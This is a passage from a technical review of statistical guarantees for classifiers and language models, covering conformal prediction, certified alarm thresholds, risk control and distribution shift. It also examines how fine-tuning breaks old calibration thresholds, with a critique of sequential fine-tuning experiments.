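Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. Suppose half of all inputs get a single label, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half get every possible label. Overall coverage is again 90%, but an operator who acts automatically on single labels will be wrong 20% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size.

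In general, coverage cannot be guaranteed for every individual input, for much the same reason that tight certificates cannot be obtained for continuous probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the discrete case separately, because inputs that recur often enough can each have their own threshold.

### Certified alarm thresholds

An alarm filter needs a threshold rather than a set of labels, and its operator usually has a limit on false alarms. Suppose the limit is 1% of harmless messages, and the calibration set has 1,000 harmless messages. The operator sets the threshold at the tenth highest harmless score and flags every message that scores above it. By the rank argument, a new harmless message is flagged with probability 10/1,001, or just under 1%. Angelopoulos and Bates use this method to detect outliers.

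As with coverage, 1.0% is an average over calibration sets. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and, on each, followed the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold with an observed false-positive rate of at most 5%. The true rate was within this limit for only about half of the thresholds. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

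Neyman-Pearson classification, named after two statisticians who studied the same trade-off in hypothesis testing, keeps one kind of error below a limit with high probability and then makes the other as rare as possible. Tong and colleagues find the threshold with the binomial distribution. Let t be the score that exactly 1% of all harmless messages exceed. Nobody knows t, but a threshold breaks the limit only if it is below t. Suppose the operator uses the fifth highest of the 1,000 harmless scores, so that four are above the threshold. This threshold can be below t only if at most four of the 1,000 scores are above t. Each score independently has a 1% chance of being above t, so the probability of four or fewer is

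Σ (j = 0 to 4) C(1000, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(1000 − j) = 0.029

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose j messages out of 1,000. Replacing 4 with other numbers gives the following table.

| Harmless scores above the threshold | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

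For 95% confidence, the operator can therefore set the threshold no lower than the fifth-highest score, which leaves four scores above it. The average false-positive rate is then half the 1% limit, so the filter catches fewer harmful messages than it would at 1%. More data narrows this gap. With 10,000 harmless messages, the operator can leave 83 scores above the threshold, and the average rate is 0.84%.

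The strictest threshold this method can choose is the highest score among the harmless messages, so it needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) of them, where α is the limit on the false-alarm rate and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 95% confidence, that means 59 harmless messages for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

The earlier certificate for the filter's false-positive rate required a threshold fixed before anyone saw the labelled messages. Here the operator chooses the threshold using those messages, and the proof accounts for that choice. The exact binomial calculation also gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality at low rates. With 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality has a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so it could not certify a 1% limit even if the filter raised no false alarms.

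The method can also limit missed cases. Tong and colleagues applied it to 6,365 observations from a project that forecasts state-led mass killings. Sixty of the observations preceded a mass killing, and half of those were held out to set the threshold. Their results suggested that a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, could keep the share of missed killings below 20% with 90% confidence if forecasters accepted false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations. By the binomial formula, the threshold can miss at most two of the 30 held-out cases to meet this limit.

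The proof assumes the harmless messages are independent draws from one distribution, which Tong and colleagues name as a limitation. The proof gives no lower bound on how many harmful messages the filter catches.

### Risk control

Coverage and false-positive rates treat each prediction as either right or wrong, but some errors are a matter of degree. For example, a program that outlines tumours in scans may miss a tenth of one tumour and half of another. Risk control extends the certificates to the average of any loss that measures such errors, provided the loss has a known maximum.

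Conformal risk control, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe it, applies when making the output more cautious can never increase the loss. Marking more pixels as tumour, for example, never increases the share of tumour pixels missed. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the developers choose the least cautious setting whose average loss on the calibration set is at most α − (1 − α)/n. With α = 10% and n = 1,000 scans, that limit is 9.91%, and the expected loss on a new scan is at most 10%. For coverage with 200 examples, the limit on the observed miss rate is 9.55%, which allows at most 19 misses, so the threshold is again the 181st smallest score.

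This guarantee is an average over calibration sets. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, published in 2021 by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence over the random draw of the calibration set. It requires that a more cautious setting never increase the expected error. Learn then Test, a later method, drops that requirement, so it can also limit the share of a program's reported findings that are wrong, which can rise or fall as the program reports fewer of them.

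Learn then Test starts from the hypothesis that a candidate setting's true risk exceeds the limit, and keeps the setting only if a statistical test rejects that hypothesis. One such test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed risk on n examples is below the limit α, the p-value is exp(−2n(α − observed risk)²), which bounds the chance of seeing a risk this low if the true risk were over the limit. With 1,000 examples, a limit of 10% and an observed risk of 6%, the p-value is exp(−3.2), or about 0.041, so a setting tested on its own passes at 95% confidence.

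Testing many settings makes it more likely that one exceeding the risk limit will pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of settings. With 20 settings, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0025, and therefore an observed risk of at most 4.5%. Alternatively, the developers can order the settings before seeing the data, usually from most to least cautious, and test each at the full 5% until one fails. With an exact binomial test and a 1% limit on false positives, this procedure also allows up to four false alarms among 1,000 harmless messages.

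Learn then Test can enforce several limits at once. In one of Angelopoulos and Bates's examples, a classifier may reject unfamiliar inputs but must not reject more than 5% of familiar ones, and its sets must contain the true label for at least 90% of the inputs it accepts. A setting passes only if it meets both limits, so its p-value is the larger of the p-values for the two limits.

### A certificate for language-model systems

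Developers of language-model systems often try many prompts and settings on the same labelled questions and report the best result. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) bounds the true error rate of whichever configuration the developers choose, even if they check the results repeatedly and stop when they like. A configuration, which Li and Long call a recipe, includes the prompt, the number of answers sampled, the rule for combining them and everything else that affects the output.

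For a list of M recipes and n questions, the bound holds for all recipes and all stopping points at once with probability 1 − δ:

kl(observed error, true error) ≤ [ ln M + ln( 2√n × n(n + 1) / δ ) ] / n

Here kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how far apart two error rates are. Li and Long tested four recipes for the language model gpt-4.1-mini on 659 school mathematics problems. The chosen recipe had an error rate of 3.9%, and the certificate for δ = 5% was 10.9%. On 660 other problems the error rate was again 3.9%. Most of the gap between 3.9% and 10.9% comes from the freedom to stop at any time, which accounts for about 13 of the 21.3 in the numerator. The choice among four recipes accounts for only 1.4.

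Without such an allowance, selection can make ordinary error bars unreliable. In one test, a standard upper bound with a nominal failure rate of 5% fell below the error on the remaining problems in 22.5% of random splits. The certificate held in all 12,000 selections checked.

Li and Long assume that the questions are independent draws from one distribution, that losses have a known maximum, and that the developers fix the recipes and their weights before seeing any calibration data. A recipe that was not chosen in advance needs a new audit with fresh questions.

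Two certificates for language models that act as safety classifiers, or judges, have similar conditions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that a judge misses. Its guarantee can lapse if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model changes, and it does not cover attackers who adapt to the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of a judge that evaluates another model's answers. Its bound requires the judged model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt, and the distribution of prompts, to stay the same. Fine-tuning the judged model can therefore invalidate the certificate even if the judge is unchanged.

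### Calibrated probabilities and valid sets

Calibrated probabilities can produce valid prediction sets directly, but only if the classifier is fully calibrated, meaning that among all inputs with the same list of probabilities, each label occurs with its listed probability. If the list is 0.60, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.03, the first two labels include the true one for 92% of these inputs. Adding labels in decreasing order of probability until their probabilities sum to at least 90% therefore gives at least 90% coverage within every such group, and so overall.

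Many calibration studies check confidence calibration, which concerns only the probability of the predicted label and is weaker than full calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a classifier always gives its three labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the labels are right 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the set containing the first two labels has 70% coverage instead of the 95% implied by their predicted probabilities.

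A certificate that bounds the error in a classifier's probabilities also bounds the coverage of its prediction sets, with the same margin of error. If histogram binning gives a message a 0.04 probability of being harmful, and the certified error is at most 0.05, the true share of harmful messages in that bin is at most 9%. The prediction set containing only "harmless" therefore includes the true label for at least 91% of messages in that bin.

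Prediction sets can be valid even when the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated. If the developers of the news classifier square every probability before computing the threshold, each article gets the same set of topics as before, just as squaring the filter's scores left its flagged messages unchanged. Coverage therefore stays the same, but if the original probabilities were calibrated, the squared ones are not.

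## The assumption that calibration and deployment match, and what its failure costs

Certificates computed from a calibration set depend on the assumption that scores and labels at deployment are distributed like those in the set. Two common forms of this assumption are exchangeability and stationarity. Changing the model can break both, even if the inputs stay the same.

### Exchangeability and stationarity

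Let Z₁ to Zₙ be the calibration examples and Zₙ₊₁ the next example, each consisting of the classifier's score for an input and that input's label. These n + 1 examples are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. So do 201 articles drawn at random, without replacement, from an archive of 1,000, although these draws are not independent, since an article drawn once can't be drawn again.

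Stationarity is weaker than exchangeability, because it requires only that a single input has the same joint distribution of score and label at deployment as at calibration. Suppose spam arrives in campaigns of several hundred near-identical messages, and the share of spam stays constant for years. Each message then has the same distribution, but 200 consecutive messages may all belong to one or two campaigns. They resemble each other far more than they resemble a message from next year, so they are not exchangeable with it, and a threshold computed from them can be badly wrong.

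Each proof uses the assumption in one particular step.

| Certificate | Step that uses the assumption | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | The expected share of positives among a bin's calibration examples equals the share among its future inputs | Independent draws from an unchanged distribution of scores and labels |
| Conformal coverage | The new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores | Exchangeability |
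| Binomial alarm threshold | Each harmless calibration message has the same chance of scoring above t as a future harmless message | Independent draws from an unchanged distribution of harmless scores |

If the developers fine-tune the model but keep the old threshold, the calibration scores come from the old model and the next score comes from the new one. Swapping the next score with a calibration score then changes the joint distribution, unless the two models' scores happen to be distributed alike. All three steps fail, even though the inputs and labels are still exchangeable.

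### How certificate papers of 2026 state the assumption

Mouzouni proves that conformal coverage holds for any AI system, however biased, provided the system stays fixed. The procedure produces a threshold that is valid for the system being calibrated, but the theorem does not guarantee that the same threshold remains valid after an update. Mouzouni lists an update between calibration and deployment among the cases that break exchangeability, and recommends recalibrating on fresh data from the updated system.

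Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, study a question-answering service whose operator repeatedly replaces its language model, documents or thresholds. They state that a threshold calibrated for one model provides no guarantee for its replacement. Their guarantee assumes that, between updates, the score of each correct answer has the same distribution as in the calibration data. An update may change that distribution only if it comes with a new certificate.

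The assumption also appears in work on language-model judges. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) corrects a judge's ratings with a small set of reference ratings, but doesn't prove a certificate. The method assumes that the reference items come from the same distribution as the items to be corrected, and that neither the judge nor the human raters drift afterwards. Morandi calls such drift the primary failure mode in production, but the experiments use a simulated judge that doesn't change, so they don't measure how often drift happens.

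Other papers also warn about this condition. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about medical images, says that its certified threshold limits the average error only if calibration questions and later questions are exchangeable. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) certifies programs that check a language model's reasoning on school mathematics problems. It warns that a valid certificate is not evidence that the checker is safe to use on another task or to train another model against. In its data, the error among accepted answers varied with the task and the optimization method, and the certificate did not reveal this variation.

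### Unchanged accuracy with failed calibration

Developers who test an update usually look at accuracy first, but an update can make a classifier's probabilities wrong without changing its accuracy. A classifier with two classes typically computes a logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and converts it into a probability. Suppose fine-tuning doubles every logit, which squares the odds. If the classifier correctly gave an input a probability of 0.8, the odds were 4. After the update they are 16, and the classifier reports 16/17, or about 0.94. Doubling a logit does not change its sign, so every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

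A hypothetical filter illustrates what happens to the certificates. Before the update, it was perfectly calibrated, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its operator had set an alarm threshold of 0.9 for a 1% false-positive rate. The operator had also computed a conformal threshold for 90% coverage, so that a prediction set includes every label the filter gives a probability of at least 0.316. These figures ignore sampling error.

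| | Before | After doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.097 |
| False-positive rate at the stale threshold of 0.9 | 1% | 6.25% |
| Coverage with the stale conformal threshold | 90% | 83.6% |

The false-positive rate rises sharply because doubling the logits squares the odds, so an input with an original score of 0.75 (odds of 3) now scores 0.9 (odds of 9). Coverage falls because many prediction sets lose the less likely label. The share of inputs that receive both labels drops from 37% before the update to 19% after it. Accuracy and AUROC don't reveal any of these changes. In this simple case, dividing the logits by two would fully reverse them, but the operator would first have to know that they had happened.

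Real updates also change decisions, and these changes can be missed if only accuracy is measured. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned a Qwen language model on medical questions and compared its decisions with the old model's on questions from other fields. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of the decisions changed, including 7.7% that switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Steady overall accuracy would therefore not make it safe to keep using an old certificate for, say, legal questions.

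### Model drift and data drift

When both the model and the population change, lost coverage has two sources, which Shihab and colleagues separate with a short proof. Let F(q; model, population) be the coverage at threshold q, which is the share of inputs whose true label has a nonconformity score of at most q. The old threshold q₁ gave coverage of at least 1 − α with the old model on the old population, and the question is how much of that coverage remains with the new model on the new population.

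1. The loss at q₁ is at most the largest gap between the old and new versions of F at any threshold. This is their Lemma 1, and it follows because q₁ is one of those thresholds.
2. Add and subtract the coverage of the new model on the old population. The gap is then at most the sum of two gaps, one in which only the model changes and one in which only the population does.
3. For the model, suppose the update moves every score by at most η. An input can then cross the threshold only if its old score was within η of it. If the density of old scores near the threshold is at most M, the share of such inputs on either side is at most Mη, and coverage cannot change by more than that.
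4. For the population, use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to the same event. "The true label is in the set" is one such event, so coverage can't change by more than this distance.

Shihab and colleagues write η as L × d, where d measures how far the model's weights have moved and L limits how much any score can change per unit of that distance. Their Corollary 5 is then

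lost coverage ≤ M × L × d(old model, new model) + TV(old population, new population)

where lost coverage means the shortfall below 1 − α and TV is the total variation distance.

For the filter with doubled logits, every quantity in the model term is known. The largest change in any score is 0.150 and the density near the threshold is at most 0.93, so the bound allows a loss of 14 points, compared with an actual loss of 6.4. In practice, nobody could do this calculation before deployment. L has to hold for every possible input and label, and no one knows a useful value for a network with billions of weights. Finding one is even harder with the score Shihab and colleagues use, −ln p, because it grows without limit as the probability of the true label approaches zero. M is the easiest constant to estimate, since it describes the old model's scores. The total variation distance covers inputs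 and labels together, and estimating it for data as varied as text would require strong assumptions about the two populations.

We can estimate the gap in step 1 by running labelled examples through the new model. But anyone with suitable labelled examples can compute a new threshold directly from them and doesn't need the bound. The corollary therefore explains how coverage is lost but gives no usable limit on the loss.

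How the coverage loss is split between the model and the population also depends on which change is counted first. Suppose coverage is 90% originally, 83% for the new model on the old population, and 78% after both changes. Counting the model change first attributes 7 points of the loss to the model and 5 to the population. If the old model covers 88% of the new population, counting the population change first attributes 2 points to the population and 10 to the model. The total is 12 points either way, but the model's share has no single value when the two changes interact.

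### A changed population with the same model

If only the population changes, much more is possible. The most general result comes from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. They give each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and use the weighted scores to set the threshold. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states their bound as

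coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of examples and the same sequence with calibration example i and the new input swapped. If the examples are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

Suppose a news classifier has 100 calibration articles from last year, with a distance of 0.2, and 100 from this month, with a distance of zero. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 100 × 0.2 / 201, or about 10 percentage points. If the developers give last year's articles a weight of 0.25, the possible loss drops to about 4 points, but those articles contribute less to the calibration. The operator can run the method without knowing the distances, but needs them to say how much coverage is left.

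More specific assumptions allow a correction instead of a bound. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the input is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. Suppose 20% of a filter's calibration messages are in Spanish, and its prediction sets cover 70% of the Spanish messages and 95% of the others. Overall coverage is 90%. If Spanish messages grow to 60% of traffic, coverage falls to 80% even though the filter has not changed. Weighting each Spanish example by 3 and each other example by 0.5 makes the calibration set match the new traffic, and the threshold computed from it restores overall coverage to 90%.

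This correction needs the likelihood ratio. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) identifies the key assumption as knowing this ratio, and makes the same assumption. Developers can estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs, but errors in the estimate then affect coverage. Weighting can't help with inputs that were absent from the calibration data, since there are no scores to weight. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) also points out that the new population must be fixed in advance, independently of the calibration data. Users who reword blocked messages would violate this condition if the filter's threshold was set using the calibration data.

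Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes how this reduces reliability. A common rule of thumb for the effective size is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². With 40 Spanish examples and 160 others, this gives 200² / 400, or 100 instead of 200. The standard deviation of the coverage rises from about 2.1 points to 3.0.

Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The halving of harmful messages in the first section was a label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas extended weighted conformal prediction to this case in 2021, and Angelopoulos and colleagues derive both corrections from the same principle. Each example's weight is now the new frequency of its class divided by the old one, so the operator has to know how common each class has become.

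Unlabelled data can supply this too. The original filter in the first section flagged 72.2% of harmful and 37.5% of harmless messages at a threshold of 0.5. If it now flags 45.1% of all messages, the share of harmful ones must be (45.1 − 37.5) / (72.2 − 37.5), or 22%. This works only while the filter's two rates stay the same. Fine-tuning can change them, so a later change in the share of flagged messages could come from either the model or the population.

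For the same reason, reweighting does not make a threshold set on an old model's scores valid for a new model. The weights determine how much each calibration score counts, but the scores still come from the old model. If the model changes and the population doesn't, every weight is 1 and the weighted method returns the old threshold. With the doubled logits, coverage would stay at 83.6%. The developers first have to run the calibration examples through the new model, and can then weight the new scores if the population has also changed.

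Dubey and Huo simulated a service that replaced a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with a 0.5-billion-weight one. The target was a miss rate of at most 10%, where a miss is an answer set that omits the correct answer. The service had a miss rate of 8.9% with a threshold calibrated on the new model's scores and 15.4% with one calibrated on the old model's scores. Because each calibration set had only 100 questions, the certified upper limit on the miss rate was 17.5%. The old threshold's miss rate was above the target but below this limit, so a monitor that compared misses with the limit would not have raised an alarm.

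### Calibration examples in the training data

Recomputing the threshold restores the guarantee only if the calibration examples were not used to update the weights, a condition that Shihab and colleagues include in their recovery theorem.

If calibration examples leak into the fine-tuning data, the model will usually fit them better than new inputs. Suppose there are 200 calibration articles, the threshold is the 181st smallest nonconformity score, and the developers accidentally trained on 100 of the articles. In the worst case, the model gives the true topics of those 100 articles probabilities near 1, so they have the 100 smallest scores. The threshold is then the 81st smallest score among the 100 articles that didn't leak, and average coverage is 81/101, or 80%, instead of 90%. If 20 articles leaked, worst-case average coverage would be 161/181, or 89%.

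The developers can't detect the failure from the calibration results, because 181 of their 200 articles are still covered. A leaked harmless message has a similar effect on an alarm filter. Training on the message lowers its harmfulness score, which lowers the threshold, so new harmless messages set off more false alarms than the certificate allows.

Calibration labels can leak into a classifier's probabilities without any training. In *Calibration Count Reuse*, Chopra (2026) examines methods that adjust these probabilities to match how often each class occurs in the calibration set, and then calibrate on that same set. Each calibration example adds to the count of its own class. In the method Chopra analyses, a new input draws on its class's share of probability without having added to that share, so its true label gets slightly too little probability.

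This tiny disadvantage can ruin coverage if nearly all the examples would otherwise have equal scores. Chopra constructs a case with 20 equally common classes, 200 calibration examples and a 90% target. Before the adjustment, the classifier is always right and has an average confidence of 91%. A new input's prediction set contains its true label only if at least 20 calibration examples belong to its class. The expected number is 10, so coverage is only 0.27%.

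With real image classifiers, the loss of coverage was modest. Chopra tested 27 combinations of classifier, data set and calibration size. Coverage was 87% to 89% in the nine combinations with two calibration examples per class, and the shortfall was statistically clear in eight of them. With six or twenty examples per class, there was no clear shortfall.

### One calibration set for many updates

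A calibration set can lose its validity even if nobody trains on it. Suppose developers produce 20 fine-tuned versions of a filter, keep the threshold fixed, and accept any version that raises at most four false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages. This is the earlier test for a 1% limit, and a version with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1% passes it 2.9% of the time. If all 20 versions have a true rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 44%. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers this chance, but the developers don't know by how much.

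Dividing the 5% among the 20 versions, as in Learn then Test, would allow each at most one false alarm. Li and Long prove that some stricter limit of this kind is unavoidable without further assumptions. They construct M candidates that all have a true error rate of 50%, and show that, with at least a fixed probability, the lowest observed rate is below 50% by an amount proportional to √(ln M / n). Any certificate that accounts for choosing the best candidate has to cover that gap.

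Using fresh data is less demanding. Dubey and Huo let the operator compare any number of candidates on past data, choose one, and only then draw new labelled examples to certify it. The certificate needs no correction for the rejected candidates, because they had no influence on the new examples. Alternatively, the developers can declare a list of candidates in advance and certify them on one set, dividing the 5% as before.

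The chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate grows over a long series of updates. Dubey and Huo calculate that it reaches 99.4% for 100 independent certificates that each have a 5% chance of being wrong. Dividing the 5% equally among them brings this down to 4.9%. An operator who doesn't know how many updates will follow can give the r-th certificate a share of 6/(π²r²) of the 5%, since these shares add up to 1. The first certificate then has a 3.0% chance of being wrong and the tenth 0.03%, so later certificates need more data or looser limits. Discarded attempts count too, because otherwise the operator could keep trying until one passed by luck.

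*RubricWorld* (2026), which repeatedly edits the instructions of an automatic grader, makes the same distinction. A certificate for one edit covers only the chosen version and that round's fresh sample. A claim about the whole series of edits needs a shared error budget, and the paper describes results without one as empirical analyses.

### When an old certificate survives an update

The simplest case is an update that leaves all the relevant scores unchanged. For example, changing a language model does not affect a separate spam filter that never reads the model's output or internal states. A certificate for the false-positive rate also still holds after a known, strictly increasing rescaling of the scores if the developers move the threshold to match, as with the squared scores in the first section. For the doubled logits, they would move it from 0.9 to 0.988.

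An operator can also certify known updates in advance. If one of Dubey and Huo's declared lists includes both the current model and its planned replacement, each with its own threshold, the operator can switch between them without a new certificate as long as the population stays the same.

Most fine-tuning meets none of these conditions, but an old certificate for decisions can still be useful if few decisions change. A message can become a new false alarm only if the old and new filters disagree about it, so the new false-positive rate is at most the old one plus the share of harmless messages on which the filters disagree. Measuring disagreement needs no labels. If the filters agree on all 598 randomly chosen messages, they disagree on at most 0.5% of traffic, with 95% confidence. If at least 90% of traffic is harmless, that is at most 0.56% of harmless messages. An old limit of 1% then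 becomes a new limit of about 1.6%, with a failure probability of at most 10% (5% from the old certificate and 5% from the disagreement estimate). The same method works for coverage if the operator counts changed prediction sets instead of changed decisions.

Agreement between two filters doesn't show that either is right, so relying on the old certificate requires the population to be the same as when the developers computed it. Agreement also covers only decisions at the chosen thresholds. For example, doubling a filter's logits changes none of its decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but only one of the two versions is calibrated.

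A useful update should change some decisions, which limits this argument. In one of Usama and Qadir's tests, a new policy was meant to apply to 8.9% of inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions on those inputs, which alone is 2.1% of all decisions. They therefore ask developers to declare, before training, the region of inputs where the update should change behaviour, and then bound the share of changed decisions outside it. An old certificate for inputs outside the region could be extended by that share, but inputs inside it need a new one.

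When Usama and Qadir used standard LoRA fine-tuning to adapt models to a new field or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared region. Their best methods, which train the new model to keep the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts, could certify a 5% limit on changed decisions outside that region. That much change is tolerable for a certificate of 90% coverage but far too much for one that limits false positives to 1%. They could not certify any update for open-ended chat, where processing the prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers.

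## Experiments with sequential fine-tuning of language models

Proofs can show that a stale threshold has lost its guarantee, but not how much coverage it loses in practice. In an April 2026 preprint, Shihab and colleagues measured this loss by fine-tuning language models on one task after another and testing them on earlier tasks with the old thresholds. They report that coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy. Several of their numbers are inconsistent with each other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An experiment without fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that a threshold can fail while the model's answers stay nearly the same.

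### Design

Shihab and colleagues used five models: Pythia with 410 million and with 1.4 billion weights, Llama-3 with 1 billion and with 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained each model on eight sequences of tasks:

- six language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence
- six harder language tasks from SuperGLUE
- general reading questions followed by legal questions
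- general reading questions followed by medical questions
- general reading questions followed by programming problems
- exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in five bands of increasing difficulty
- news from five subject areas, one after another
- a mixed sequence that alternates between the legal, exam and news sequences

The fine-tuning method was LoRA with rank 16, applied to the attention layers. The model trained on 10,000 examples per task for three epochs in batches of 32, or about 940 steps. Another 1,000 examples per task were for calibration and 2,000 for testing. Each task had a conformal threshold set for 90% coverage, which stayed fixed while the model trained on later tasks. The test and calibration questions came from the same task, so any loss of coverage beyond sampling error came from the change in the model. The experiment therefore measures model drift and not data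 drift, as defined in the earlier decomposition.

### Coverage and accuracy losses

Across the seven classification sequences, which exclude programming, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. Shihab and colleagues report that coverage fell 3.4 ± 0.5 times as much as accuracy. Dividing the averages gives 3.8, and the difference could arise if they averaged the ratios from separate runs. In the example they highlight, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its initial value.

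Results for individual tasks varied widely around these averages. Pythia-1.4B's coverage fell by 53 points on MNLI, a GLUE task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On some other tasks, the model's coverage rose to 100%. Its coverage loss also varied with the order of the GLUE tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across five random orders. ECE changed during the sequences too, with the largest jumps on tasks with more classes, such as MNLI.

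The researchers sampled 32 programs for each programming problem and counted the problem as covered if at least one program in the prediction set passed its tests. By this measure, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell by 25 points. They call this part exploratory because the coverage theorem does not apply to programs sampled this way.

### Why coverage can fall further than accuracy

Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, while coverage also depends on the probabilities of the other answers. Suppose the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Before an update, a model gives a wrong label 0.50, the true label 0.40 and the remaining labels 0.10 in total. After the update, these probabilities are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The top answer is wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but the true label has dropped out of the prediction set.

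This kind of overconfidence can't push coverage below accuracy as long as every set contains the top answer. A model with 90% coverage and 88% accuracy can therefore lose at most 2 points of coverage by becoming more confident in the same answers, while a model with the same coverage and 50% accuracy can lose up to 40. Llama-3 8B had 61% coverage, so its accuracy on those questions was at most 61%, unless some of its sets left out even the top answer.

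Sets can leave out the top answer when an update makes a model less confident. An accurate classifier may have a threshold that admits only labels with a probability of at least 0.8. If its top probability drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the set is empty. A less accurate classifier needs a more lenient threshold, perhaps 0.05, so the same loss of confidence would add labels to its sets and push coverage towards 100%. This may explain why coverage rose on some Pythia-1.4B tasks.

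Shihab and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results, that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of the scores more than it changes the top answer. As evidence, they compare the score distributions before and after each update using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two distributions at any threshold. This distance explains 89% of the variance in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explains 18%.

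The comparison with accuracy is less informative than it looks, because the paper's Lemma 1 already guarantees that coverage can't change by more than this distance. Some association between the distance and the change in coverage is therefore built in, while the lemma gives no such bound for accuracy. The 89% figure does show that when the largest gap was large, the gap at the stale threshold usually was too, which the lemma doesn't guarantee. It doesn't show why the scores moved.

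A new threshold brought coverage back to about 90%, and the researchers also conclude from this that the models had not lost their abilities. This doesn't follow, because recalibration restores coverage for any model, however bad. A model that had forgotten a task would still reach 90% coverage, but with larger prediction sets, so set sizes are better evidence of whether the models lost abilities.

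### Methods that preserve accuracy

Shihab and colleagues tested ten of the many methods for stopping a model from forgetting earlier tasks. They used Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence, again with stale thresholds. Losses are in percentage points.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to important weights | 4.1 | 28.5 |
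| Synaptic intelligence | Does the same with another measure of importance | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | Trains the model to reproduce its old outputs | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Experience replay, 1% | Mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Experience replay, 5% | Does the same with more examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates that would harm stored examples | 2.9 | 24.6 |
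| O-LoRA | Keeps the adapters of different tasks orthogonal | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| PackNet | Reserves part of the weights for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| DualPrompt | Learns short prompts instead of new weights | 2.1 | 23.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | Does the same with combinations of prompts | 2.0 | 22.9 |

Experience replay with 5% of the examples was the best method for preserving accuracy. It removed 80% of the accuracy loss but only 31% of the coverage loss. Accuracy still fell by 1.7 points and coverage by 22.8, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the larger drop.

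Methods that lose less accuracy still tend to lose less coverage. Across the ten methods, the correlation between accuracy loss and coverage loss is 0.89, so on this one sequence accuracy loss accounts for about 79% of the variation in coverage loss, compared with the 18% that Shihab and colleagues report for their wider comparison. In *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris (2025) found that their conformal measure of a model's confidence on earlier tasks correlated strongly with its accuracy on those tasks across four benchmark data sets, but they did not measure the coverage of a stale threshold.

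PackNet's 30-point loss is odd. In its original form, PackNet freezes the weights reserved for a task and, when it returns to that task, uses only the weights that were available when the task was learned. The scores should therefore be unchanged, and the old threshold should still work. The loss suggests that this version of PackNet worked differently or ran out of free weights during the sequence.

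### Problems with the study

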